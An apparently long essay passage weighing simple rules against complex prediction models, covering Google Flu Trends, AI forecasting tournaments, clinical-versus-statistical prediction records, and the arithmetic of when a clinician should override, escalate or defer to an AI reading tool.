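The hiatus rule, which classifies customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase, also relies on recent behaviour. Wübben and von Wangenheim took the cut-off from managers at an airline and a clothing company and applied it to at least 2,330 customers per firm. They compared it with the Pareto/NBD model, which they fitted to the first half of the data. The rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and the model 27%. For the clothing company, the figures were 17% and 25%. For an online CD retailer, the rule and the model had the same error.

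Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of 60 data sets on events that may recur, including purchases, hospital admissions and terrorist attacks. In that study, the hiatus rule predicted more accurately than logistic regression and random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Gigerenzer and von Wangenheim co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent replication, but its 60 data sets make it unlikely that the first result, from two companies, was a fluke.

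These studies are better evidence for simple rules than for the stable-world principle. Nobody measured whether the customers' habits had changed between the two halves of the data, and a nine-month rule could also predict best in a steady market if a customer's last purchase provides most of the useful information. William Sherden's comparison of economists' forecasts with simple rules is more direct evidence about stability. Economists did better on very stable quantities such as government spending, the simple rules did better on volatile ones such as interest rates, and the two were about equal on the growth of national output.

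### Held-out data and changed populations

Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a model on new cases. The contests between take-the-best and regression used out-of-sample testing, in which the researcher draws the training and test cases at random from one set. In out-of-population testing, the new cases come from a different population, such as a later year or another region, so this kind of test, unlike the first, can include a surprise like the swine flu.

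If a hospital held back a random fifth of its 2025 scans and the CT tool read 95% of them correctly, this would show that the tool had not merely memorised its training scans. The hospital still would not know how well the tool would work with a scanner bought in 2026. Similarly, the comparisons between take-the-best and regression do not show that simple rules cope well with change.

A test on later data can show how well a model performs under changed conditions only if conditions change during the test. Google tested its model on a season after the training period and got a correlation of 0.97, because that season resembled the earlier ones. Methods that prevent overfitting also offer limited protection against change. Castle argues that strict selection of variables can control overfitting. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google's model failed even though 50 million search terms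 had been cut to 45. Both can be right, since a relationship may be real in the training data and still disappear later.

### Gigerenzer's claims about current AI

Gigerenzer applies the principle to today's models without much qualification. In an interview with the AI company Fractal, he said there was no evidence that deep learning does better under uncertainty than the simple rules people use. El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* quotes him as saying, "AI works well where tomorrow is like yesterday; under uncertainty, it falters." He advises anyone offered an AI application to ask whether the situation is stable or uncertain and, if it is uncertain, to avoid current AI and solve the problem themselves. He was still making this case in April 2026, when he discussed the limits of language models in an unstable world with Nahai (2026) in *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*. He also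 thinks the principle holds for larger models, and in the 2022 excerpt he applies it to every algorithm that uses the past to predict a future nobody can determine.

The recent successes of AI in mathematics fit the principle. Models have solved important open problems in a field where the rules are fixed, a valid proof stays valid, and a person or a program can check each step. Plentiful data on the exact question are evidently not required, since an open problem has no solved examples of its own. A model can instead make many attempts and discard those that fail the checks.

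### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting elections, wars or company decisions is a harder test, and a good one for Gigerenzer's claim about uncertainty. The test has to use events that are still undecided. For a past event, the model may have been trained on text that reports the outcome, and instructing it to ignore that information does not remove its influence on the forecast, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026).

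ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, meets this condition. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By then, the typical forecast from the general public had dropped to 22nd place, behind many models.

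The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison set improving AI systems against an old measure of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the Institute lists the same caveat.

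A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this weakness, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The newest results, dated 1 December 2026, are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. The professionals keep some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

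Simple baselines have done better against AI than most people have. On ForecastBench's platform questions, forecasters see a recent market price, which is the probability implied by people's bets. Copying it is close to the recency rule. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price shown. In a stricter test against the price on the day forecasts were due, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

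These results support part of Gigerenzer's view. Under uncertainty, a one-line rule beat most of the complex systems entered. But the rule is simple only for its user, because the price already combines the work of many traders, some of whom may use models. The best AI systems also appear to add something to it, as the best people do.

His advice to solve uncertain problems oneself does not survive the comparison. It might suit a superforecaster, but an ordinary member of the public was already less accurate than many models in 2025. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a skilled forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now finds them close to human performance, and reports that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. (He works with an AI forecasting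 company.)

Castle's point about adaptability may explain why these systems do better than Google Flu Trends did. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it for relevance and recency, and combines several models' forecasts. It is far more complex than Google's weighted sum, but it does not depend only on what was true when its models were trained.

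The tournaments mostly don't test the hardest cases. Their questions are well defined, with rules set in advance for deciding the answer. Half of ForecastBench's platform questions have a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which means traders consider them nearly settled. None of the results covered here measures accuracy specifically in the weeks just after a shock. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far the models' success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A civil servant weighing a policy usually needs to answer that kind of question.

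### An ill-defined problem

Deciding whether symptoms need a doctor is less well defined than a tournament question, because patients describe their symptoms incompletely and people can disagree about how cautious to be. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) gave ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Thinking, 45 descriptions of real patients and had them recommend emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. They ran each case ten times on each model, under three different prompts.

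The default prompt was just a request for a classification. The other two came from research on how experienced people decide in practice. Under the recognition-primed prompt, the model had to look for a familiar pattern, imagine carrying out the matching action, and change the plan if it would not work. Under the data-frame prompt, it had to form a first explanation and revise it as the details supported or contradicted it.

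| Prompt | All cases correct | Self-care cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 63.3% | 13.4% |
| Recognition-primed | 67.6% | 29.8% |
| Data-frame | 66.7% | 24.6% |

Both prompts helped, and nearly all of the gain came from the 13 self-care cases, where the models had unnecessarily recommended seeing a doctor. The overall results are less impressive given that 30 of the 45 cases called for non-emergency care, so always recommending it would have been right 66.7% of the time. That rule would be dangerous because it would miss every emergency, but the study included only two emergencies, so it can't show how safe the models are either.

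The study is evidence that human strategies can improve a model's advice on an ill-defined problem, but not that people should replace the model. Earlier research cited by Kopka and Feufel found that laypeople do slightly worse than language models at this task. Knowing that a model nearly always recommends a doctor is more useful to a reviewer than knowing its average score, because that recommendation hardly distinguishes patients who need a doctor from those who don't.

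### When a change is a reason to override

A change that weakens the model is a reason to override it only if the reviewer, or a simple rule available to her, is more accurate than the model after the change. Suppose the hospital's new scanner reduces the CT tool's accuracy from 95% to 80%. The clinician was right 85% of the time with the old scanner. If the new images confuse her too and her accuracy falls to 70%, replacing the tool's readings with her own would lose ten correct answers in every hundred. If she stays at 85%, it would add five. If neither is accurate enough for the decision, she should send the scan to the radiologist.

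The recency rule passed this test in the flu case because the CDC supplied a new count every week. Nobody checked whether a doctor's hunch would have passed, and doctors had seen the same winter epidemics as the model. Most single decisions have no equivalent of last week's count unless someone records how the tool's recent recommendations turned out.

The flu case suggests several signs that a reviewer can watch for. The examples for the CT tool are invented.

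| Sign of change | Google Flu Trends | CT tool | Requires known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall mostly on one side | Too high in 100 of 108 weeks | Nearly all recent errors are missed bleeds | yes |
| Errors grow as the model ages | The first two versions got worse with time | Radiologists correct it more often each month | yes |
| A simple rule starts to do better | Last week's figure was more accurate | A short checklist catches bleeds that it misses | yes |
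| New cases look different | Flu in summer, more young patients | A new scanner, or many more children | no |
| People produce the data differently | Healthy people searched out of curiosity | Doctors order scans for milder injuries | no |

One-sided errors can show up quickly. If a model were equally likely to be too high or too low each week, and the weeks were independent, the chance of eight errors in a row on the same side would be 1 in 128. Real errors often persist from one week to the next, so such a run is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, but it still justifies a closer look.

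The clinician can notice signs such as a new scanner before outcomes are known, but they are weaker evidence that the tool's accuracy has changed. A new scanner may not affect it, and nobody has measured how often such signs are false alarms. When she notices one, she can ask the radiologist to read the next few dozen scans and compare those readings with the tool's and her own.

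## Human judgment compared with consistently applied rules

A clinician who notices a new scanner may remember that a one-line rule beat Google's flu model, and conclude that she should trust her own reading over the tool's. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. In some situations, simple rules predict better than complex models.
2. People judge by simple rules.
3. So in those situations, people predict better than complex models.
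4. So in those situations, a reviewer should override the model.

The first premise is sound as far as it goes, since take-the-best finished slightly ahead of regression on the 20 data sets of 1999.

The evidence that people judge by simple rules is mixed. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, cite an experiment in which German students followed the recognition heuristic in 90% of the cases where it applied. But they suspect that clinicians avoid take-the-best, because the rule needs a roughly correct order of cues and clinicians seldom get the feedback needed to learn one. Clinicians also have to justify their decisions, and experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who must do so process information more thoroughly. Katsikopoulos and his co-authors offer this as a possible explanation and did not observe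 clinicians at work.

Even if both premises were true, they would not show that people predict better than complex models. In the contests, a computer applied each heuristic identically to every case, but a person may forget the heuristic, misread a cue, or make an exception because a case feels different. Testing how well people predict requires comparing their actual judgments with a formula's, which researchers have done since the 1920s.

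### The record since 1954

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons of human and statistical predictions of outcomes such as students' grades, recovery after electroshock therapy and parole violations. The statistical method did at least as well as human judgment in all but one. According to the economist Jason Collins, in Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, Meehl was generous to count that one as a win for human judgment.

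William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The algorithm was more accurate in 63 of them, the expert in 8, and the two tied in 65, according to a second article by Collins, *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, in Behavioral Scientist. Experts very rarely beat the algorithm, though the algorithm won in fewer than half of the studies. More training or information did not help the experts catch up, according to Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues. Interviewing the patient put them further behind, while medical data narrowed the gap.

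Some of these comparisons were unfair to the experts. In many of Meehl's studies, the formula received a short list of relevant predictors, whereas the clinicians had to find them among much more information. The philosophers Bishop and Trout suitably limit the general finding in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. Their "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" is that, in social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more so, when both use the same evidence.

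The formula does not have to be a good one. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The faculty rated the students some years after admission, and Dawes tried to predict these ratings from each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity.

| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
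|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Regression, checked on students not used to fit it | 0.38 |
| The same three facts with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is the least certain because only 23 of the students had comparable ratings. The committee had also admitted all of them, so its ratings probably varied less than they would have among all applicants. This tends to lower a correlation.

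A formula derived from an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments without using the true diagnoses, so the regression reflected only how much weight that clinician gave to each test scale. For 26 of the 29 clinicians, the regression's diagnoses were more accurate than the clinician's own.

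Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of people's judgments outperform the people themselves. Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some highly skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. A formula's success can therefore depend on how its inputs are prepared.

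### Noise in human judgment

Goldberg's regressions contained nothing the clinicians did not already know, so the regressions' advantage must have come mainly from consistency. People given the same information twice often reach different conclusions. Psychologists call this inconsistency noise, although in the formula for prediction error it would count as variance, not noise. In one study that Collins cites, nine radiologists judged on two occasions whether the same stomach ulcers were malignant. The correlation between a radiologist's first and second judgments ranged from 0.60 to 0.92.

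A standard result in statistics shows what such inconsistency costs. If random scatter is the only problem, then

correlation of actual judgments with outcomes = correlation of the consistent policy × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between a judge's two sets of answers. Suppose that a radiologist's way of weighing the signs would correlate 0.50 with the truth if she applied it identically every time. With a reliability of 0.60, her actual judgments correlate only 0.50 × √0.60, or about 0.39. A formula that copies her policy recovers the rest.

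Noise only partly explains why consistently applied rules can outperform human judgment. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. On this view, a reviewer contributes most by deciding what to look for and recording it accurately, and a rule should combine the information.

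### Simple rules on both sides

In his notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says he has trouble reconciling this record, in which experts seem to do worse than the simplest formulas, with research that seems to show people judge well using simple heuristics. He lists three ways to resolve the conflict, including the possibility that clinicians do about as well as a human brain can in the time available, and says he can't choose between them.

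Collins's resolution is that the winning algorithms were themselves simple. Many of Meehl's formulas only counted the factors for and against a diagnosis, and the most complicated were regressions that someone had probably worked out by hand. The sociologist Ernest Burgess also used tallying to predict parole outcomes in Illinois in the 1920s, scoring each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and adding up the scores. Recht (2025) gives the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also assessed parole candidates. The first was correct for 85% of the men he expected to succeed and 30% of those he expected to fail, and the second for 80% and 51%. Burgess's tally was correct for 86% and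 51%, even though it had to classify everyone and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

The two literatures therefore support the same practice, which is to write a simple rule down and apply it mechanically.

### The reply from unstable settings

An advocate of human judgment can answer that these contests mostly took place in stable settings, where past cases were a good guide to new ones. Collins concedes this and writes that unstable environments need more study before the algorithms get all the credit.

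Recht takes the objection further, arguing that the statistical rule wins almost by definition in the contests Meehl chose. There were only a few possible outcomes, the data were machine-readable, and the researchers scored each method by its average success. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will respond to a drug. Without further information, the best policy is to predict "will respond" for all 100, which gives 70 correct answers. A doctor who predicts success for 70 and failure for 30, without being able to tell which patients are which, can expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Any variation in her predictions that isn't based on real information lowers her accuracy.

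By the same argument, the record of statistical rules stops applying when the population changes faster than anyone updates them. It also doesn't extend to open-ended questions, for which Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable. A request to draft a treatment plan or a policy is open-ended, and judging the draft may require the same expertise as writing it, even though the decision to accept it can look like a yes-or-no question.

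The old contests didn't test whether people do better than formulas in unstable settings, so they aren't evidence either way. Recht adds that if new cases are nothing like past experience, neither the clinician nor the formula has a basis for judging them.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals' intuitions are trustworthy. Klein, a psychologist, had studied the successes of firefighters and other experts in the field, while Kahneman had mostly studied errors. They expected to disagree but largely agreed. They argue that skilled intuition is recognition of a pattern stored in memory, prompted by something in the situation. It requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

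Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified the cues, including some that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the share price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician had frequent intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. They kept coming true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease.

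These conditions weaken the argument for relying on human judgment in unstable settings, because a change that makes a model's training data obsolete may also make the reviewer's experience obsolete. After a change of scanner, for example, the clinician needs feedback on the new images before her intuitions about them deserve trust.

According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms clearly outperform people when cues are weak, because people miss faint regularities and apply those they find inconsistently. Algorithms also clearly do better when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, an experienced professional with good feedback may well match an algorithm.

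A clinician's skill may not extend to reviewing an AI tool's readings. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some tasks in her field but not others. The clinician may be very good at recognising a seriously ill patient, but she can't learn when the tool fails if nobody tells her which of its readings turned out to be wrong. She also can't rely on feeling sure, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. She may still be good at noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. But this doesn't tell her the right answer, so it is a better reason to escalate the case than to override the tool.

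### Broken-leg cases

Meehl described one kind of case in which a person should overrule even an excellent formula. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the probability of a cinema visit near zero.

The broken leg justifies an exception for four reasons. It is rare, so the table contains few or no similar Fridays. (If broken legs were common, the table should have a column for them.) It is decisive, since a man in a hospital cast almost certainly won't go out. Anyone can verify it, whereas "he doesn't seem in the mood" depends on the observer. And it is not an input to the model, so the table's 90% doesn't account for it.

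The last feature matters because the evidence that formulas outperform experts comes largely from cases where the formula had all the relevant facts the experts had. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) therefore separates decisions by whether the person is likely to have information that the model did not. When she has such information and also makes the final decision, the paper proposes using past outcomes to tell her how well she and the model are each expected to do on the current case.

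It can be hard to know what information a model's score already reflects. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains how a clinical model can pick up doctors' judgments from records of their actions. If a tool's input shows that someone ordered an urgent scan, its score may already reflect that person's suspicion of a bleed. A reviewer who then raises the score because she also suspects a bleed may count the same evidence twice. But the order might have followed from a routine protocol, in which case it is weak evidence that anyone suspected a bleed.

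People find too many exceptions to rules, which Collins describes as "seeing broken legs everywhere". In an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, participants predicted the success of MBA students and could earn money for accuracy. Practice rounds had shown them that an algorithm predicted better than they did, but they generally didn't use it. In the freestyle chess tournaments that began in 2005, where players could consult programs during the game, the best players overruled the program only a handful of times per game. Some grandmasters did badly because they overruled it more often.

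Meehl's remedy was to record each time a clinician says that a case is different, and later count how often such claims were right. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". If the claims were right less often than the actuarial table, the clinician should follow the table.

### The break-even point

The count needed to justify overriding is easy to derive for a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose that a reviewer overrides *n* recommendations, and that the model was wrong in a share *e* of them. Overriding reverses every answer. It corrects *ne* errors and spoils *n*(1 − *e*) correct answers, so the net gain is

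*ne* − *n*(1 − *e*) = *n*(2*e* − 1)

This is positive only if *e* is greater than one half, so overriding helps only in cases where the model is wrong more often than right, whatever its overall accuracy.

Suppose the CT tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The clinician overrides 50 of its readings. If she picks them at random, she will correct about 5 errors and introduce about 45. Now suppose she is skilled enough that 20 of the 50 are errors, four times the usual rate. She still changes 30 correct readings to wrong ones, so the number of correct readings falls from 900 to 890. Her overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of the readings she picks are wrong, which is more than five times the usual error rate.

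| Model's overall error rate | How many times the usual error rate she must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 2% | 25 |

As models improve, a reviewer needs a sharper eye for their errors to be of any use in overriding them.

The same arithmetic applies to a warning sign. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of the tool's 100 wrong readings and 5% of its 900 correct ones. It marks 60 wrong readings and 45 correct ones, so overriding every marked case gains 15 correct answers. If it instead appears in 10% of the correct readings, it marks 90 of them, and overriding loses 30 correct answers. When a tool errs in 10% of cases, a sign must be more than nine times as common among wrong readings as among correct ones for overriding to improve accuracy.

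### Unequal costs and more options

A missed bleed is worse than a needless treatment, and this moves the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a bleed although the tool reports none. Deferring has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed bleed, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless treatment. Overriding is therefore better if

*p* > cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed bleed)

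If missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician should override a tool that reports no bleed when she thinks the probability of a bleed is above 1/21, or just under 5%. When the tool reports a bleed, she should dismiss it only if she is more than 95% sure that it is wrong.

With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can know that the model is wrong without knowing which answer is right. Let *e* be the share of the cases she overrides in which the model is wrong, and *q* the chance that she picks the right replacement in those cases. If all errors are equally bad, overriding helps only when *eq* > 1 − *e*, or *e* > 1/(1 + *q*). If she finds the right replacement half the time, the model must be wrong in more than two thirds of the cases she overrides.

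Escalating changes the decision more than either of these. Return to the clinician whose patient fell and takes a blood thinner, two facts that the tool did not have. They are verifiable and unknown to the tool, but probably not decisive. Say that 10% of such patients have a bleed when the tool reports none. Set the cost of a needless treatment at 1, that of a missed bleed at 20 and that of the delay in consulting the radiologist at 0.5, and assume that the radiologist is always right. The expected costs are then:

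| Chance of a bleed that the tool missed | Defer | Override and treat | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Escalating has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a missed bleed is between 2.5% and 50%, so she should call the radiologist about this patient. If the radiologist sometimes makes mistakes, the last column must include the expected loss from those mistakes, and the range becomes narrower.

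## How to weigh your own judgment against the model's

Under the break-even condition, a reviewer should override the model when it is probably wrong, but the condition doesn't include a way to work out that probability. Suppose the clinician thinks she sees a small bleed on a scan that the tool has reported as clear. She has to decide how much weight to give her own reading against the tool's. Philosophers have long asked how much a layperson's opinion should count against an expert's, and they disagree about whether it should count at all.

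### Replacing reasons or adding to them

The philosopher of law Joseph Raz argued that a person has good reason to follow an authority if doing so makes her more likely to act on the reasons that apply to her than weighing them herself would. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, explains how she extended this idea from actions to beliefs. If someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons, not just be added to them. The main argument for this replacement, which philosophers call preemption, appeals to track records. If a radiologist reads scans correctly more often than a clinician does, each adjustment the clinician makes towards her own view risks moving away from the more reliable answer.

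On the rival "total evidence" view, an expert's opinion is one more piece of evidence, though often a weighty one. Its defenders point out that experts may not have considered everything a non-expert knows. Preemption also has odd consequences when the expert and non-expert already agree, a problem raised in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). For example, a student who has proved a theorem would have to stop relying on her proof once she heard that her professor believed the theorem too. Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that neither always adding an expert's opinion to your own reasons nor always replacing your reasons with it is right as a general policy.

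Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI. He thinks some AI systems are reliable enough to count as epistemic authorities, whether or not they have beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, likewise defend AI as a potential source of such authority without claiming that it is an expert. But Lange considers preemption riskier with AI than with people. A radiologist may hesitate or explain herself, while a tool that only prints a score does neither. Users may assume that a very accurate tool has already allowed for what they know, even when it had no access to it. And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained score has no reasons left. (This last objection fits a scoring tool better than a language model, which can offer reasons at length, good or bad.)

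Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, with four conditions for withholding or reconsidering deference:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers by default, so in practice this is closer to preemption than its name suggests. The last condition is also easy to meet. The clinician meets it whenever her patient takes a blood thinner that isn't among the tool's inputs, though most of those patients have no bleed. She then has a reason to stop deferring automatically, but she still needs to know how likely the tool is to be wrong.

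### What disagreement shows

If the model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2%. Only the model is right in 18%, and only the reviewer in 8%. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the model is right in 69% of those (0.18/0.26). When they agree, they are right 97% of the time (0.72/0.74).

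If she can't tell one disagreement from another, she should follow the model every time, as preemption recommends. But her own reading is still useful, because the chance that the model is right rises from 90% to 97% when they agree and falls to 69% when they don't. If she discarded her reading, she would assume 90% in every case and would not know which cases to escalate.

Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both may miss a bleed because it is tiny or because the patient moved. Such correlated errors change both figures, even if each judge's overall accuracy stays the same:

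| Cases in which both are wrong | Cases in which they disagree | Model right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 8% | 14% | 86% | 91% |

The more a reviewer's errors overlap with the model's, the less their agreement proves. If the model is more accurate, greater overlap also makes it more likely to be right when they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the gap between the model's accuracy *m* and the reviewer's accuracy *h* comes entirely from those cases. If they disagree in a share *d* of all cases, the model is right in a proportion 1/2 + (*m* − *h*)/(2*d*) of the disagreements, which grows as *d* shrinks. The more accurate judge is therefore right in most disagreements, however much their errors overlap.

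This holds for all disagreements taken together, but the direction of a disagreement also matters. Suppose 10% of the clinician's patients have a bleed. Suppose also that, both among patients with a bleed and among those without, the tool is right 90% of the time, the clinician is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Tool's reading | Clinician's reading | Share of patients | Chance of a bleed |
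|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | No bleed | 65% | 0.3% |
| No bleed | Bleed | 17% | 4.7% |
| Bleed | No bleed | 9% | 20% |
| Bleed | Bleed | 9% | 80% |

When only the clinician sees a bleed, the tool is right 95% of the time. When only the tool reports one, it is right just 20% of the time, because bleeds are rare and many positive readings are false alarms. Across all disagreements, the tool is right 69% of the time. With the costs assumed earlier, escalating was the best option when the chance of a bleed was between 2.5% and 50%. The chance falls within that range for both kinds of disagreement and outside it for both kinds of agreement. Under these assumptions, "call the radiologist if you and the tool disagree" would be a good simple rule, though it would send the radiologist 26% of all scans.

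### What agreement shows

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two judges, each right 80% of the time, both accept it. The first judge is four times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so her opinion changes the odds that the claim is true from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the second judge's opinion is independent, it multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or 94%. If both judges interpret the same evidence in the same way, the second opinion adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. If their opinions are independent in half of all cases and identical in the other half, agreement gives a probability of 86%.

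A reviewer and a model can share more evidence than is apparent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that both may rely on the same literature, data sets or conventional assumptions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Radiologists made this mistake with AI predictions in a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

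The order of work matters for the same reason. If the clinician looks at the tool's markings before she reads the scan, they may account for much of her agreement with the tool. A reading she writes down beforehand is better evidence, although she and the tool can still make the same mistake.

### Averaging two opinions or choosing one

When the answer is a number, such as the volume of a bleed or the cost of a policy, the reviewer can also average the two estimates. Suppose the true volume is 30 ml, the clinician estimates 24 and the tool 40. Their errors are 6 and 10, but the average, 32, is off by only 2 because the errors partly cancel. If the clinician had estimated 36, both estimates would have been too high, and the average, 38, would be off by 8, halfway between their two errors. Averaging is never worse than picking one of the two at random, and it is better whenever one estimate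 is too high and the other too low.

In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick modeled when it is better to average two opinions and when to choose one. As Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, the better choice depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy, how likely the person deciding is to spot the more accurate judge, and how much the two estimates overlap.

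If the two judges' errors are independent and neither judge is systematically too high or too low, the error variance of their average is a quarter of the sum of their individual error variances. The average is then more accurate than the better judge alone unless the worse judge's error variance is more than three times the better judge's. Positive correlation between the errors lowers this threshold, to about 1.7 times if the correlation is 0.5.

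Choosing also requires knowing which judge is better. Suppose one has an error variance of 1 and the other 4. Always choosing the better one gives an error variance of 1, and averaging gives 1.25. But someone who picks the better judge only 80% of the time gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Choosing beats averaging only if she picks the better judge more than about 92% of the time.

A third option is to weight each estimate by its reliability. If the adviser's error variance is 1 and the reviewer's is 3, the best weight on the advice is 75%, which gives a variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for averaging or for choosing the adviser. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting usually beats both alternatives if the person has a rough idea of the difference in ability, and that averaging is safer if the difference is small or hard to detect. Overconfidence makes weighting worse. Someone who is as accurate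 as her adviser but thinks her error variance is a third of his will give her own estimate 75% of the weight. If both error variances are actually 1, the weighted estimate will have a variance of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for averaging.

Ecological rationality applies to taking advice as well as to predicting the world. Averaging is a heuristic that ignores which judge is more accurate. Like tallying, it does well when the weights are hard to estimate. Adopting the expert's view outright, as preemption recommends, suits situations where one judge is clearly better and people can tell which one. People don't seem to match their strategy to the situation very well. In four of Soll and Larrick's experiments, participants chose one estimate in nearly half of cases and averaged in about a fifth, although averaging is the better strategy in most situations.

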